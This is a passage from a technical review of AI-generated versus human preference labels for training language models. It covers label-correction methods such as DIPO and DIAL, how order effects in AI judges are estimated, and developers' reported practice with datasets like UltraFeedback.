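The first two rows are less impressive than they look. The method is meant to remove systematic bias, such as a preference for length, but reversing labels at random adds noise instead. Reversing 40% of labels has the same effect as replacing 80% of them with coin tosses, so by the formula used earlier for position bias, about 25 such labels carry as much information as one correct label. In every 100 pairs, the 80 noisy labels therefore carried about as much information as three correct ones, and the other 20 labels were correct. The results may be due almost entirely to those correct labels. Xia and colleagues compared their policies with ones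 trained on the uncorrected mix and on all the correct labels, but not with one trained on the correct fifth alone, which would have shown how much the noisy labels added.

In the third row, the errors came from a real labeller, Qwen3-1.7B, and the correction closed less of the gap. However, a larger Qwen3 model labelled these pairs in place of human raters and also judged the results.

A second method from the same paper, DIPO, drops the Bradley–Terry assumption and directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's responses to the starting model's. Its guarantee depends on the error in the AI's preferences multiplied by the error in the response probabilities, so it tolerates moderate errors in both. It requires generating new responses during training. A model again supplied the "human" labels, and in the summarisation experiment this was Qwen3-1.7B, which had earlier been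 the weak labeller. In that experiment, DIPO raised the win rate from 66.2% to 71.7%, compared with 85.3% for fully correct labels. Giving the human-labelled pairs extra weight raised it further, to 77.6%.

There is similar evidence from image generation, where *DeDPO* (2026) describes a related correction for diffusion models and reports that training on corrected AI labels matched or exceeded training on human labels alone. For language models, correction is still supported more by theory than by tests with real people and real AI bias.

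### Removing order effects before calibrating to people

AI and human labels can differ because of the order of the responses as well as because of different preferences. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) estimates each AI judge's order effect before comparing the judges with people. As in the model of Zhang and colleagues, each judge adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of choosing whichever response comes first. The rest of the log-odds is the difference between the two responses' scores, which the method estimates for each judge.

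Developers can separate the order effect from the scores by showing each pair in both orders, or by using comparisons that form a loop. Suppose a judge sees A before B, B before C, and C before A, and the log-odds for the first item are 1.5, 0.9 and −0.6. Adding these cancels the scores, because each is added once and subtracted once, so the sum, 1.8, is three times the order effect. The judge therefore favours the first position by 0.6 in log-odds. Cai and colleagues prove that any loop of comparisons can reveal the effect, as long as the order effects along it don't cancel too. A developer with old AI labels, each collected in a single order, may therefore still be able to correct them.

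After removing the order effects, the method describes the judges' scores using one direction on which they broadly agree and a few along which they differ. It assumes that human preferences are some combination of these directions, so the human labels are needed only to estimate that combination. With one shared direction and three directions of disagreement, ranking 50 items requires estimating four numbers, compared with 49 when using human comparisons alone.

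That simplification saves human labels but introduces an error if people's preferences don't fit the judges' directions. With $n$ human comparisons, the expected excess loss is about $49/(2n)$ for the human-only ranking and $4/(2n)$ plus the misfit for the calibrated one. The AI judges therefore help if the misfit is below 0.045 at 500 comparisons, or below 0.0045 at 5,000. Cai and colleagues choose the weight of the AI evidence by checking how well each weight predicts human comparisons left out of the fit, so the ranking can rely more on people as their labels accumulate.

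The study collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 AI judges on three benchmarks and reports rankings close to human rankings with few human labels. A bias shared by all 21 judges would still distort the directions, and only the human comparisons could reveal it. The method ranks a fixed set of items, so it is better suited to choosing between models or checking labellers than to labelling the new responses a policy generates during training.

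### Human labels as examples for the labeller

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline for training reward models in which human labels guide the AI labeller. For each new comparison, the pipeline retrieves similar ones already labelled by people and includes them in the prompt as examples. Several strong models then label the comparison, with the two responses in random order. The pipeline combines each model's repeated answers, then merges the results across models. Human labels go into a "gold" set and AI labels into a "silver" one. After each round, the developers check the process against a separate set of human labels.

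Worked examples lowered PaLM 2's agreement with people on summaries, but Google's researchers had picked them by hand to cover a range of topics, so retrieving similar examples for each comparison may work better. The pipeline's developers consider scores for single responses more effective than comparisons. They chose comparisons because people and models can both pick the better of two responses, and they thought it impractical to hold both to the same scoring scale.

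### What developers report doing

Many open models have been trained on AI-generated preference labels. The best-known source is UltraFeedback. In *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook cited earlier, Lambert calls it the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with starting the wide use of DPO. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page, it covers 63,932 prompts and 17 models, and GPT-4 rated responses from 1 to 5 on several aspects. About 24% of the possible prompt-model combinations have ratings, or four responses per prompt. Four rated responses yield six comparisons, or fewer if some have equal ratings.

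Some companies' published recipes also mix human and AI labels. NVIDIA's, for example, uses human labels from Scale AI. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually.

The popularity of AI labels doesn't show that they are as good as human ones. At Lambert's 2026 prices, $10,000 buys at most 10,000 human labels or at least a million AI labels. Even if one human label carried as much information as 25 AI labels, the AI labels would provide at least four times as much information for the same money, though only where their errors are random. A developer could then reasonably choose AI labels while believing each one to be far worse than a human label.

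The continued use of human labels is just as hard to interpret. Lambert reports that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic experiments find synthetic preference data comparable. The laboratories may have seen benefits that public benchmarks don't measure, such as finer control over how a product behaves, but Lambert notes that nobody has studied this. But Lambert considers the matter largely settled in favour of models for supervised fine-tuning, because they now write better example responses than most people can at scale.

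Anthropic, which introduced AI labels for harmlessness in 2022, still has people compare responses. Its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists "preference selection" among its crowdworkers' tasks, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also describes later training meant to align the model's behaviour with the company's written constitution. The card gives no figures for how many labels came from people or from models, so outsiders can't tell whether the workers label a large training set, check a small sample, or handle only the cases where Anthropic trusts its AI labels least.
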